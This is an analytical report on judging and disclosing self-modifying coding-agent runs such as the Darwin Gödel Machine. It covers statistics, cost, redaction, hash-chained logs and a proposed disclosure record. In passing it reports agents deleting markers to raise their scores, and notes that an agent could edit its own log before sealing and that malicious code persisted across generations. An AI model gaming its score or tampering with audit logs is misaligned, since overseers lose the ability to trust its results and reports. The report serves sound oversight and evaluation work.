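
| Comparison | Difference, in points | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, against no self-improvement | 11.0 | 7.3 | −3.2 to 25.3 |
| Full system, against no open-ended exploration | 26.7 | 6.5 | 13.9 to 39.4 |
| No self-improvement, against no open-ended exploration | 15.6 | 8.4 | −0.8 to 32.1 |

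The advantage over the variant without an archive is well beyond what chance in the choice of tasks would explain. The advantage over the variant without self-improvement may be real, but the counts are also compatible with no difference. This uncertainty is a problem because the second comparison is the one that tests whether agents get better at improving themselves.

These intervals assume that the tasks are independent draws from a large pool and that the two versions' results are unrelated. They don't account for variation between runs or for choosing each version as the best of its run.

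Selecting the best-scoring version probably inflated the score of the variant without self-improvement more than that of the full system. That variant had about 26 working versions, and its best score comes from 59 tasks. If those versions were equally good, luck would have added about 12 points to the best score. The full system's final version was selected from eight, each tested on about 200 tasks. The same calculation gives about 5 points for that selection, plus some luck that the eight carried over from the first 60 tasks. Correcting both scores would therefore tend to widen the gap between them.

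The choice of tasks may have helped the full system. The first 60 tasks in the paper's list are 35 from the Django project and 25 from Sphinx, and the other 140 are 118 from Django and 22 from Astropy. Sphinx tasks made up about 42% of the 60-task test for the two controls and 12.5% of the 200-task test for the full system. If Sphinx tasks are harder than Django tasks, the full system had an easier test. The control without self-improvement scored 39.0%, one success short of the 40% threshold for taking the 200-task test.

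Per-task records allow a fairer comparison, restricted to the tasks that both versions attempted. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't affect the difference. If only the first version solves b tasks, only the second solves c, and they share m tasks, then

difference = (b − c)/m

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/m) / m

Suppose the full system's version solves 30 of 59 shared tasks and the control's solves 23, a difference of 11.9 points. If the first solves eight tasks that the second fails, and the second solves one that the first fails, the standard error is 4.8 points, and the result would be decent evidence of a real advantage. If those counts are 18 and 11 instead, the standard error is 9.0 points, and the result could easily be chance. The totals don't distinguish the two cases, but anyone who downloads the DGM's archive can do this calculation with the actual per-task results.

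### What the money bought

The DGM cost $22,000 on SWE-bench, compared with $10,000 for each control. Zhang and colleagues defend the higher cost by arguing that a costlier method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that stagnates. That argument is reasonable if the cheaper method would still stagnate with the same budget. For $22,000, a team could run a control twice and keep the better result, which would add about 0.56 × s to the control's score. With the value of s from Polyglot, that increase is 1.3 points, far less than the 11-point gap. If s on SWE-bench were near the top of its plausible range, the increase would be 8 points.

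The paper's cost breakdown gives a price only for testing, which works out at about $5.83 per SWE-bench task. At that price, the archive's 6,006 evaluations would have cost about $35,000 of the roughly $42,000 spent on the three runs. This leaves about $7,000 for proposing and making the edits, and for any tests that left no record. These figures are rough, and if the tasks cost 20% more than the quoted price, nothing would be left. Still, testing clearly took most of the money. Running the last 140 tasks on each of the full system's eight leading versions would have cost about $6,500, more than half of the $12,000 difference in cost between the full system and each control.

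A single total hides three kinds of spending that affect the result differently:

- **Modification** pays for the proposals and edits. A system that spends more here may produce better versions.
- **Testing** pays for information. More of it leads to better choices of parent and less luck in the winner's score, even if the edits are no better.
- **Failed attempts** pay for versions that can't run or edit code, and for work lost in crashes. The DGM had about 39 unusable versions out of 80, and each control had about 54.

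A cost breakdown by iteration matters because spending and success affect each other. The DGM gave its longest test only to versions that had already done well, so its higher scores caused part of its higher cost. With costs for each iteration, a reader could compare the full system's best score after it had spent $10,000 with what the controls achieved for the same money. A plot of scores by iteration can't support this comparison because iterations differ in cost.

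*Huxley-Gödel Machine* makes a more careful comparison. Wang and colleagues gave the same seed agent and a limit of 800 evaluations to HGM, the DGM and SICA, a third system that always modifies its best version so far. They then measured the CPU-hours, the processor time set aside for each run.

| System | SWE-bench score, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot score | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |
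| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |

HGM's lead over the DGM on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60, with a standard error of about nine percentage points. The Polyglot percentages correspond to 18 and 16 tasks out of 59, also a difference of two. These scores also come from the tasks that guided the search. The saving in CPU-hours is much larger, but it doesn't show that HGM uses the language models less. HGM starts a new job as soon as a processor is free, so some of the saving is probably time that the other systems spent waiting.

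The limit of 800 evaluations doesn't equalize the number of modifications either. With the published setting, HGM's rule for adding versions would produce about 55 by the end (800 to the power of 0.6). The DGM normally runs 60 evaluations on every version that works, so it could have tested only about 13 in full. In the SWE-bench experiment, GPT-5 made the modifications and the cheaper GPT-5 mini solved the test tasks, so the shared limit covered only the cheaper model's work. Wang and colleagues report a combined cost of about $5,000 for these experiments across all three systems, so a reader can't compare the systems by price.

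The team deserves credit for keeping SICA's broken SWE-bench run in the table and disclosing what went wrong. The run hit repeated errors after 360 evaluations, when its inputs became too long for the model. Without that disclosure, readers would not know that its 50.0% score reflects less than half the budget of the other runs.

### Reporting a score together with its budget

Machine-learning researchers faced a similar problem before agents could modify themselves. A team that tries 100 settings for a model and reports the best result will usually beat a team that tries ten. *Show Your Work* (2019), by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, proposed reporting the expected best score as a function of the number of tries. In its case studies, which method scored higher depended on the budget. The budget a method needed to match its published score also varied drastically between two earlier papers.

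For a self-modifying system, each whole run would count as one try. Versions within a run wouldn't count separately, because each one depends on its parent. Suppose four runs end at 30%, 34%, 38% and 46%. Across the six possible pairs of runs, the better score averages 41.3%. A reader could then compare this with another system's expected best score from two runs, instead of comparing one team's best of four, 46%, with another team's only attempt.

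Researchers have disagreed about how to calculate this estimate. The original method in effect allows the same run to be drawn twice, which gives 40.3% in this example. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that this method is biased, with estimates that tend to be too low, and derived an unbiased one. In response, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. This suggests that a small bias can be acceptable if the estimates vary less. With three or four runs, any of these estimates will be rough, so it is better to publish every run's score and cost and let readers choose the method.

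An expected best score still partly reflects lucky selection if it is calculated on the tasks that guided the search. A team can avoid this by using those tasks to pick the best run from each sample of runs, then averaging the picked runs' scores on a fresh test.

Recent work on self-modifying agents has adopted part of this. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* plots the best accuracy found so far against CPU-hours, so readers can compare the systems at any budget on the chart. But it shows only one curve per system, so readers can't tell how much another run would differ. Cost is an obvious obstacle to repeating runs, since three DGM runs on SWE-bench would cost about $66,000. Running 60 tasks costs about $5 on Polyglot, compared with $350 on SWE-bench, so a team that can afford only one run on an expensive benchmark can still measure the variation between runs on a cheaper one, as Zhang and colleagues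 did.

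## What may be withheld, and how to trust a log its author keeps

A team can publish the score and cost of every run without revealing much. The files behind those numbers are more sensitive because they contain the harness, answers to test tasks and anything the agent read while it worked. Teams will want to withhold some of this, and readers then have to decide how far to trust a record that the team itself keeps and has edited.

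### Reasons to withhold

Companies that sell agents often build them on the same language models as their rivals, so the harness is much of what makes a product different. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a packaging error exposed the 512,000 lines of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that people copied them within hours. A rival could run a leaked harness through a self-modifying search and sell the rewritten version as its own.

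Li and colleagues tested whether the owner could still recognize such a copy. Their agent played a text game about household tasks, using a table of likely places to look for each object. They hid a secret key in the order of places that were about equally likely, so that a customer could later check whether a suspect agent searched them in the same order. They detected the key in 62 of 76 copies whose table file the search had rewritten. But when a copier asked for more general code, 75% to 100% of rewrites lost the key, and a copier who knew the method could shuffle the places without measurably hurting the agent's performance. A company that publishes its harness therefore can't count on proving later that someone copied it.

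Personal data is another reason to withhold parts of a log, which can include names, emails and passwords from the files the agent opened. European privacy law also gives people a right to have their data erased, which is hard to reconcile with a log that nobody is supposed to alter.

Some logs could help people do harm. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which a malicious component survived for 8 to 21 generations in the DGM and a similar system. An attacker might learn from the full record of such a run which edits persist. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own advice on making a mark persist could also help malicious code persist, but they published it anyway.

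Published answers to test tasks can leak into training data. When Ding and colleagues reran the DGM's tests, they withheld the patches, partly for this reason and partly because they didn't want to relicense other people's code. They released only verdicts, identifiers and content hashes (fingerprints that change whenever a file does).

### Who decides what is secret

Readers lose little in that case when the patches are withheld. The DGM's patches are still in its public archive, so a reader can download one, compute its hash and confirm that it is the file Ding and colleagues tested. A hash is much less useful when only the author has the file, because it commits the author to one version but readers can't learn from it what the file contains.

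The main objection to withholding is that the people who decide what is secret also want the result to look good. Suppose an engineer repairs a scoring script mid-run and the repair contains proprietary code. If the repair also raised the score by making the test easier, the company could still honestly call it a trade secret, and readers would never learn why the score went up.

Yin and colleagues' rule is that redaction may hide a log entry's content but not its existence. Without this rule, they point out, a reviewer can't tell private evidence from missing evidence. The rule is a better compromise than a ban on all secrecy, which would probably lead companies to publish nothing.

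Here are three entries from an invented log in their format, with the second one redacted:

| No. | Time | Visible part | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 14:02 | Fitness record: `agent_7`, judged by `tests_1` | 11 of 20 |
| 42 | 14:10 | Steering command from an engineer to the scoring program, with `tests_2` as its effect | Hidden as a trade secret, hash given |
| 43 | 14:31 | Fitness record: `agent_7`, judged by `tests_2` | 15 of 20 |

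A reader can still infer that a person changed the scoring between two tests of the same agent, and that its score rose by four tasks although its code stayed the same. This 15 therefore can't be compared fairly with an earlier agent's score under `tests_1`. The reader can't tell whether the engineer fixed a real fault or loosened the test, but knows which entry to ask about.

If the team deleted entry 42, the numbering would skip from 41 to 43. If it also renumbered the entries, the reference to `tests_2` would break the rule that every reference must point to an earlier entry or a marked import. But if the team also deleted entry 41 and relabelled the test in the last entry, the log would show an ordinary score of 15 and no sign of the changes.

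The visible part of each entry has to include its type, its time, the role of the actor and links to other entries. Otherwise, a log could follow the rule while hiding the contents of every row. Each redaction should also give a reason, and readers should be able to count the hidden entries. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents are allowed to do, redaction is logged as an event. The software clears the encrypted content of old rows and marks them as redacted, but it never deletes a row. This partly resolves the conflict with erasure requests, because the personal data becomes unrecoverable while the record of the decision remains.

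A reader can sometimes guess a short entry from its hash. If entry 42 said only "threshold lowered to 10", a reader could hash the same sentence with every number from 1 to 20 and see which one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the entry before hashing it. The team keeps both secret, and if it reveals them later, anyone can recompute the hash. *Mandato* (2026), another design for agent logs, uses hash commitments for sensitive values so that a team can disclose them later.

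### Hash chains, signatures and timestamps

To stop the team from quietly deleting or rewriting entries, the software can link them together. It computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself, its number and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, entryᵢ)

H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. If someone edits entry 42, h₄₂ changes, and so does h₄₃, which depends on it. A reader who recomputes the chain will find that these hashes no longer match the recorded ones. Redacting content doesn't cause a mismatch as long as the chain covers a hash of the hidden content and not the content itself.

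A hash chain alone gives little protection against the person who keeps it. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents in biology, explains that whoever controls the log can rewrite it from any point and recompute every later hash. They can also delete entries from the end, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. To detect either change, a reader needs the latest hash and the number of entries from someone other than the log's keeper.

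A digital signature shows that the holder of the signing key approved this version of the log. It prevents outsiders from altering the log unnoticed, but the team holds the key and can also sign a rewritten log.

An outside timestamp brings in somebody else. Under a common standard called RFC 3161, it works like this:

1. The team's software sends the latest hash to a timestamp authority, which never sees the log.
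2. The authority adds the time, signs the hash and the time together, and returns them.
3. A reader later recomputes the chain and checks that it produces the hash the authority signed.

If the hashes match, nobody has changed those entries since the authority timestamped them. But a team could still invent an entry just before the timestamp, so one timestamp at the end of a two-week run proves little about what happened on day 3. Hourly timestamps are much better, and a two-week run would need only 336. If an entry dated 14:10 is missing from the log that the authority stamped at 15:00, someone added it after 15:00.

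The team could still keep two logs, have both timestamped and publish the more favorable one. It could also do ten runs and publish only the best. A public list of runs, with an entry made before each one starts, would make this harder because readers could count the runs that never appeared in a paper.

### Predictions with and without an outside witness

Researchers already use hashes to show that they made a prediction before they saw the data. Before 96 of their runs, Li and colleagues saved files stating how often they expected the hidden table to survive, then recorded the files' SHA-256 hashes in their own project log. Anyone who gets the files can check them against the hashes. But a date in a team's own log is only as reliable as the team, so the hashes alone can't prove that the predictions came first.

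There is some reason to believe that Li and colleagues wrote their predictions before seeing the results. They report several that failed, including three out of four in a test of whether license notices and safety checks survive rewriting, and people who wrote predictions afterwards would probably have made them match the results. They also mark every result they analyzed without a prior prediction.

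Ding and colleagues pushed their protocols and code to a remote git server before collecting the main data. An author can give a git commit any date, but the server may have its own record of when the commit arrived. With little extra work, both teams could have sent the hash to a timestamp authority to give readers independent evidence of the date.

### Why a sealed log can still be incomplete

Suppose Ben raises a time limit during a run and doesn't log the change. In another run, nobody touches the limit, and the log is identical. Both logs have valid hashes, signatures and timestamps, so nobody can tell the runs apart by checking the logs. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof along these lines and concludes that such safeguards can't establish that an agent did nothing forbidden. The same reasoning applies to a claim that no human intervened.

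The paper also cites a preprint in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in agent logs. A hash chain over the harness's own log detected none, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28. The test was small, but the hash chain's failure is to be expected, since a hash chain protects whatever the harness writes, true or false.

Other designers accept this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists completeness as a non-goal, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a matching hash doesn't automatically prove who wrote a record or whether it is true. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this can be true only for decisions that pass through its own software. An engineer who opens a terminal on the same machine may bypass it.

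One genuine entry showing that a person changed the scoring can therefore refute a claim of "without human intervention", but genuine entries about other things can't confirm it, however many there are. Confirming it requires a record that someone else keeps and that would have shown the intervention. A cloud provider's login records are a good candidate. If they show an engineer connecting at 2 a.m. and the intervention log has no entry for that time, an auditor can ask what the engineer did.

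### What NovaFabric can do so far

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, describes open-source software that combines most of these tools. It records an agent run in a folder of files called a Run Capsule, which the user can then seal. The separate methods are old, as an earlier paper on the system, *NovaFabric* (2026), acknowledges, and the contribution is to apply them together to a whole agent session. The October report labels each feature by how finished it is:

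| Feature | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Record model calls and remove known kinds of secrets | Works |
| Sign a capsule, timestamp it and add it to an append-only log | Works, but sealing and timestamping are optional |
| Rate how well a signature identifies the signer | Experimental |
| Encrypt one person's data so that deleting the key erases it | Experimental |
| Record human approvals and overrides | Experimental |
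| Store less content at the "minimal" setting | Planned |
| Have an outside party confirm the software's separate ledger | Planned |

NovaFabric distinguishes an intact record from a trustworthy one. Anyone can set up a timestamp authority and sign any time they like, so the software labels a valid timestamp "unanchored" unless the reader names an authority to rely on. If the recorder drops events because it can't keep up, the capsule includes a note of the loss, and the seal covers that note.

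Recording adds little time to a long run. In the project's own measurements, it added about 4.6 seconds per run and about half a millisecond per recorded call. Checking a log of a million entries takes one or two seconds.

A team should still be careful before publishing a capsule, because NovaFabric stores full prompts and responses at every setting. Its scanner searches only for known patterns, so it misses passwords, several kinds of access key and most personal data. The encryption feature covers only data that the software identified and encrypted during recording.

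A self-modifying agent could also edit its own log before the log is sealed. The program under study can write to its capsule folder while it runs, and the software computes the files' fingerprints only after the program has finished. The software removes links and other special files that the program may have planted, but an edited log file would apparently still get a valid seal. An agent that deletes markers to improve its score, as some DGM agents did, might also edit its log. Saving each iteration as a separate capsule and storing it out of the agent's reach would limit the damage to one iteration.

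Software that checks seals can also be wrong. Until version 0.107, the release described in the report, NovaFabric could accept a timestamp whose signature it couldn't verify, and one of its web functions reported altered evidence files as valid. Seyedkazemi Ardebili, to his credit, lists these faults. He also writes that the report contains no evidence from independent verifiers or adopters.

### Three levels of access

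Different readers can see different amounts of the same log:

| | Public | Outside evaluator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees | Type, time and links of every entry, with scores, costs and hashes of hidden content | Hidden content, in confidence, and agent versions to run | Whatever the law allows it to demand |
| Can check | Whether entries are missing and how the search chose its winner | Whether a hidden change affected the result | Whether the team misled the evaluator |
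| Main weakness | Can't judge hidden content | Needs the team's permission and may have signed a nondisclosure agreement | May arrive long after the run, and only some companies are covered |

Hashes connect the three levels and make it hard for a team to show evaluators and regulators different versions of an entry. If the public log contains the hash of entry 42, an evaluator can check that the entry they are shown matches it, and a regulator can do the same two years later.

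The evaluator level seems most useful for trade secrets. An evaluator who reads entry 42 can test the seed agent with both `tests_1` and `tests_2` and publish the scores without describing the change. Readers would learn how much the new scoring contributed, which matters more to them than the proprietary code. Passwords and personal data rarely affect a result, so even an evaluator seldom needs to see them. For dangerous material, a government institute is probably a safer reader than a private firm, and the reporting norms for evaluators already allow this.

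### What the law requires

Few laws require outside audits of AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require them to hire any. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, with independent experts if necessary, but a provider may never face such an evaluation. Illinois SB 315 requires outside audits of frontier developers from 2028.

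These duties fall on companies that develop models. The DGM team used other companies' models and changed only the code around them, so an audit law for frontier developers would not have covered its run. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic could be covered when it runs a self-modifying agent on its own model, but none of the three laws appears to require a log for an individual research run. An auditor could ask to see a log only if the company had chosen to keep one.

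## A disclosure record for a self-modifying run, item by item

No existing standard covers everything a reader needs to judge a self-modifying run, so this report compiles its own record. Most of the fields come from published standards, logs and papers, and a few have no source.

Five of the record's eight items are information a reader would want about any such run: lineage, human interventions, discarded runs and versions, compute per iteration, and seed code. The other three help the reader interpret those five: the boundary of what the agent could change, dated changes to the search and scoring rules, and the exact versions of models and test environments. Each item has a minimum version for small laboratories and a fuller version for anyone making a strong claim of self-improvement. These two levels follow STREAM, in which McCaslin and colleagues set a minimum and a full-credit level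 for each criterion.

### Choosing the fields

A lineage needs each version's parent, code and score. A fuller lineage should also record the failure that prompted each edit and the rule for choosing that failure. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) used the DGM's logs to test whether edits fixed the failure that prompted them more often than they fixed the parent's other failures. Of 145 edits, 12 fixed the failure that prompted them, compared with about 16 expected if the choice of failure made no difference. The test was possible because the logs named each failure and the search had chosen it at random.

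A list of what the agent could and couldn't change should also include every text that people wrote for the proposal step. "The proposal step was fixed by people" is true of the DGM but incomplete. According to He, the search on SWE-bench sometimes gave the agent a goal that its designers had written, such as "solve empty patches", instead of a failed task. These goals don't seem to explain the gain, since edits that followed them changed the score by 0.34 points on average and other edits by 0.33, but readers should still be able to see them.

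*HarnessX* has a good format for this list. It lists eight points in an agent's loop where new code can attach and states what the code may change at each. For example, code that runs before a tool call may alter the tool's input, while code that runs at the end of a step may only read. The software stops with an error if code breaks one of these limits. The paper also describes edits to all nine parts of the harness, including "evaluation and reward", so a team should distinguish the checks an agent runs on its own work from the scoring that decides which versions survive.

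Fujimura's rule for discarded runs, set in advance, was to report every run that received its start message and not to exclude or repeat a run after seeing its result. After seeing three results, Fujimura departed from this plan by counting an earlier pilot as the first run and cancelling the last planned one. The paper discloses this, and readers can judge it because the plan existed before the change. A list of runs should therefore include the plan and the date of any change to it.

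Costs should separate making new versions from testing them. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) estimates that these took about 20% and 80% of its search cost. It uses the split to price a search in which a cheaper model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, does the testing at a tenth of the usual price:

0.20B + 0.80 × 0.10B = 0.28B

B is the total before the adjustment, so the corrected figure is less than a third of it. Nobody could make that correction from a single total. A rounded split makes it possible, but a file of actual costs would be better. The file should give tokens as well as dollars, because prices can be unclear even to the person paying. In one of Fujimura's runs, the agent could record only a range for one model call, $1.95 to $2.02, because it didn't know how long the provider had kept some of the input in its cache.

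*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* evolves its evaluators along with its agents, so the scoring changes by design. The record then needs to list each new evaluator as a rule change, and comparing early and late agents requires a fixed test. The paper uses tasks held out from the search, including 166 from Polyglot.

A version number may not be enough to identify the tasks a run used. Ding and colleagues found that one saved revision of the SWE-bench Pro dataset contains 642 tasks by default and 731 if the user selects the older configuration. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) avoids this problem by printing its task list. Its team asked ChatGPT to choose 60 representative tasks at random from each of two benchmarks. ChatGPT might choose differently if asked again, so the list is much more useful than the description of how it was made.

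| Item | Required fields | File | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Version, parent, changed code or its hash, who or what made the edit, score | Git repository and `versions.csv` | Yin and colleagues |
| Human interventions | Time, role, type, reason, exact change, versions affected, whether the person had seen scores | `interventions.csv` | Yin and colleagues for actor and effect, Fujimura for types, none for whether the person had seen scores |
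| Discarded runs and versions | Every run's dates, best score and reason for ending; every version's score and fate | `runs.csv` and `versions.csv` | Fujimura for runs, Yin and colleagues for versions |
| Compute per iteration | Tokens and dollars for edits, for tests and for work lost in crashes | `costs.csv` | *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* for the split, none for lost work |
| Seed code | The code that started the run, unmodified, and its score | Tagged Git commit | Conference checklists for access, none for "unmodified" |
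| Boundary | Each part of the system, who could change it, and what enforced this | `boundary.csv` | *HarnessX* for the format, none for the requirement |
| Rule changes | Time, old rule, new rule, versions judged under each | `rules.csv` and Git commits | Yin and colleagues |
| Exact versions | Dated model names, dataset revision and configuration, task list, grader, container images, machine | `environment.json` | Ding and colleagues, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* for the task list |

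Yin and colleagues suggest that the package as a whole also include a list of file hashes, the output of a program that looks for missing references, and a few saved queries. Fujimura's records include a single command that regenerates every reported number without calling an AI model. A reviewing agent used it to reproduce the numbers in all five first drafts.

### Minimum and fuller versions

Both versions use the same required fields, but they differ in how much of the run they cover and how much a reader has to trust the team.

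| Item | Small laboratory | Strong claim | Check by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | The reported agent's ancestors | Every version, with results per task and the failure behind each edit | Apply the edits to the seed in order and compare the result with the reported agent |
| Human interventions | A dated text file, written during the run | Commands saved automatically, outside timestamps, and login records that someone else keeps | Look for logins and gaps in the run that have no entry |
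| Discarded runs and versions | Number of runs and versions, and each run's best score | A public plan before the first run, all scores, and a test on fresh tasks | Compare the plan with the list of runs, then apply the selection rule to the scores |
| Compute per iteration | One total per run, split between edits and tests | Costs for each iteration, and a test of the seed at the final agent's budget | Multiply tokens by published prices and compare the sum with the total |
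| Seed code | The tagged commit | The same, with repeated tests of the seed | Run the seed and compare its score |
| Boundary | A one-page list | The list, access permissions, and hashes of the fixed parts at the start and end | Compare the two sets of hashes |
| Rule changes | The search program's commit at the start and end | Every change, with earlier versions rescored | Check each admitted version against the rule in force at the time |
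| Exact versions | Model names, task list and grader version | Archived container images, and a repeat on a second machine | Rerun the tests on saved answers |

Apart from the intervention file, the small laboratory's version consists mostly of files the software already has. For a strong claim, the extra tests are the most expensive addition and may cost more than all the record-keeping.

### What existing instruments ask for

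In the next table, "required" means that an instrument's text calls for all of an item's required fields, and "partly" means some of them. The checklist column combines the 2019 and 2026 NeurIPS lists. METR sets no rules for other evaluators, so its column shows what it has disclosed in its own reports. The institute column uses the Canadian AI Safety Institute's list of minimum disclosures. The event contract is Yin and colleagues' table of minimum fields, with the package they propose around it.

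| Item | Reproducibility checklist | Model card | STREAM | METR reports | Institute reports | Event contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required |
| Human interventions | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly: dated faults during the evaluation | Absent | Partly: no reason |
| Discarded runs and versions | Partly: whether the project used extra compute | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly: versions, but no full list of runs |
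| Compute per iteration | Partly: compute per run | Absent | Partly: limits during tests | Partly: token budget for tests | Absent | Partly: token counts in an optional export |
| Seed code | Partly: code, or a reason for withholding it | Absent | Partly: description of the harness | Partly: choice of harness | Absent | Partly: a hash is enough |
| Boundary | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
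| Rule changes | Absent | Absent | Partly: whether thresholds came before the test | Partly: dated corrections | Absent | Required |
| Exact versions | Partly: software environment | Partly: model version | Partly: exact model, outline of the environment | Partly: model versions and dates received | Partly: system and settings | Partly: evaluator version |

Some of these marks are close calls. STREAM requires the exact model version but calls for only a high-level description of the agent's environment. It also calls for the number of evaluation runs, but those are tests of a finished model, so they don't count as discarded runs here. A model card's version number doesn't count as lineage because it doesn't identify a parent.

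None of the six instruments calls for disclosing which parts the agent could change. Five of them concern papers, finished models or tests, where the question rarely comes up. The event contract covers self-modifying agents but records only the changes that happened. A run in which the agent could not edit the scoring program is a different experiment from one in which it could but did not try, yet the log would show no edits to the program in either case.

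### A filled-in record

In this invented run, a small laboratory searches for a better coding agent. It uses 60 tasks to guide the search and sets aside 200 others. Each new version attempts 10 of the 60 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts the other 50 and enters the archive.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Seed code | Tagged commit with one prompt and two tools. It solved 15 of the 60 search tasks |
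| Exact versions | Dated model name, list of all 260 tasks, grader commit, container images |
| Boundary | The agent could change its prompts, tools and control flow. People fixed the proposal prompt, search program, scoring, tasks and model |
| Rule changes | Iteration 18: the scoring program no longer fails correct answers that print a warning. The team rescored all saved answers, and the seed rose to 18 |
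| Discarded runs and versions | `run_1`: a researcher stopped it after 12 iterations because the scores were flat. Its best version solved 19 tasks after rescoring. `run_2`: 40 versions, of which 13 couldn't edit code |
| Lineage | Seed, `v4`, `v11`, `v19`, `v26`, `v33`. Rescored results: 18, 20, 25, 24, 28, 30 |
| Human interventions | Iteration 14: restart after a reboot. Iteration 18: an engineer fixed the scoring bug, having seen the scores. Iteration 36: restart after the disk filled up |
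| Compute per iteration | `costs.csv`, summed below |

The cost file has one row per iteration. In blocks of ten, the reported run looks like this:

| Iterations | Versions kept | Edits | Tests | Lost in crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 6 | $60 | $200 | $0 | $260 |
| 11–20 | 7 | $70 | $260 | $25 | $355 |
| 21–30 | 7 | $80 | $340 | $0 | $420 |
| 31–40 | 7 | $90 | $420 | $15 | $525 |
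| All 40 | 27 | $300 | $1,220 | $40 | $1,560 |

The team also spent $30 on the seed's first test, $310 on the discarded run and $500 on tests with the 200 fresh tasks, so the whole project cost $2,400.

These tables let readers work out how costs changed and which interventions could have affected the result. The first ten iterations made 400 task attempts at $0.50 each, and the last ten made 450 at $0.93 each, so the later agents cost nearly twice as much per attempt. The second restart can't have helped the winning agent, `v33`, which already existed by then. The scoring fix might have helped, because it came just before the search chose `v11` as the parent of `v19`, and the new scores may have influenced that choice.

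### How the headline changes

With only the two original scores, the laboratory could announce that its agent had doubled its score. As it adds each item, it has to change the headline:

| Item added | What it reveals | Permissible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 15 tasks, then 30 | "The best agent solved 30 of 60 tasks, and the seed solved 15" |
| Seed code | The seed was very simple | "Starting from a minimal agent, the score rose from 15 to 30" |
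| Exact versions | The result concerns one model and one set of tasks | The same, with the model and the benchmark named |
| Rule changes | The old scoring had cost the seed three tasks | "The score rose from 18 to 30" |
| Discarded runs and versions | The winner was the best of 27 versions, in one of two runs. On fresh tasks the seed scored 28% and the winner 42% | "In one of two runs, the score rose from 28% to 42% on new tasks" |
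| Compute per iteration | The winner costs twice as much per task. With twice its usual budget, the seed scored 31% | "In one of two runs, the score rose from 31% to 42% at equal cost per task" |
| Lineage | The winner is the seed plus five edits | "Five edits raised the score from 31% to 42%", with the same conditions |
| Boundary | The agent edited only its own harness, and people wrote the proposal prompt | "Five edits by an agent to its own prompts, tools and control flow", with the same result and conditions |
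| Human interventions | Two restarts and one repair | The same, "with two restarts and one human fix to the scoring" |

The gain shrinks from 25 percentage points to 11, but the last version of the headline is more interesting because it describes an agent that improved its own code, and an outsider could check most of that claim. The first version would be equally true if an engineer had written the final agent.

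The rows are in no particular order. A team doesn't need to fit every condition into its title, but it should put them in the abstract, and the title shouldn't contradict them.

### Three claims and the records they need

To support the claim that the final agent scores higher than the seed, a report needs the code for both agents, exact versions and one scoring rule for both. It also needs results on fresh tasks, or at least the number of versions the search chose from. The invented run meets these conditions. On the fresh tasks, its final agent leads the seed by 14 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 23 points.

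The claim "the loop produced the gain" also requires the lineage, the boundary, the list of runs, the rule changes and the costs. The lineage matters most because, if the final agent consists of the seed and five edits, all made by the loop, those edits account for the difference between the two agents, apart from chance in the tests. The costs allow a comparison at equal cost, which in the invented run leaves a lead of 11 points, with an interval of about 2 to 20. That supports the claim for this run, but the abandoned run is a reason to doubt that the method usually works.

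This second claim is weaker than it sounds, because a loop can produce a gain without the agent understanding its own faults. He simulated the DGM with edits whose true effects averaged zero. The simulation used the DGM's rules for choosing parents and admitting versions, with variation and noise estimated from its logs. The median best score across simulated runs was 51%, compared with the 50% that Zhang and colleagues reported. The simulated scores were also fairly close to the reported ones for the control with a fixed editor (44% simulated, 39% reported) and the control without an archive (24% and 23%).

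Selection among hit-or-miss edits could therefore explain the DGM's rise. The simulation doesn't prove that it did, because He took the settings from the same runs and 90% of the simulated scores for the full system fell anywhere between 37% and 65%. The test He ran of whether edits fix their own targets would miss an edit that repaired every kind of failure equally, and it had only a 72% chance of detecting an advantage of 6 points. But He also found no sign that better agents made better edits.

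A team that claims its agent learned from its failures, or got better at improving itself, needs more evidence than the loop's final gain. It should publish the failure that prompted each edit and the results for each task, and compare the system with a fixed editor on the same budget over several runs.

The claim "The loop produced it without human help" requires all of the above and a complete intervention log. The team in the invented run can't make this claim, because an engineer repaired the scoring. They could accurately write that nobody gave the agent instructions or approved its edits, and then list the two restarts and the repair.

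If the team reruns the search with the repaired scoring and nobody intervenes, "without human intervention after the start" would fairly describe that run, as long as the list of runs includes the earlier one. "Without human help" would still be too broad because people wrote the seed, the proposal prompt and the rules of the search.

A small laboratory with an empty log and no outside record to confirm it can still write "we logged no human interventions", because that claim is only about the log.
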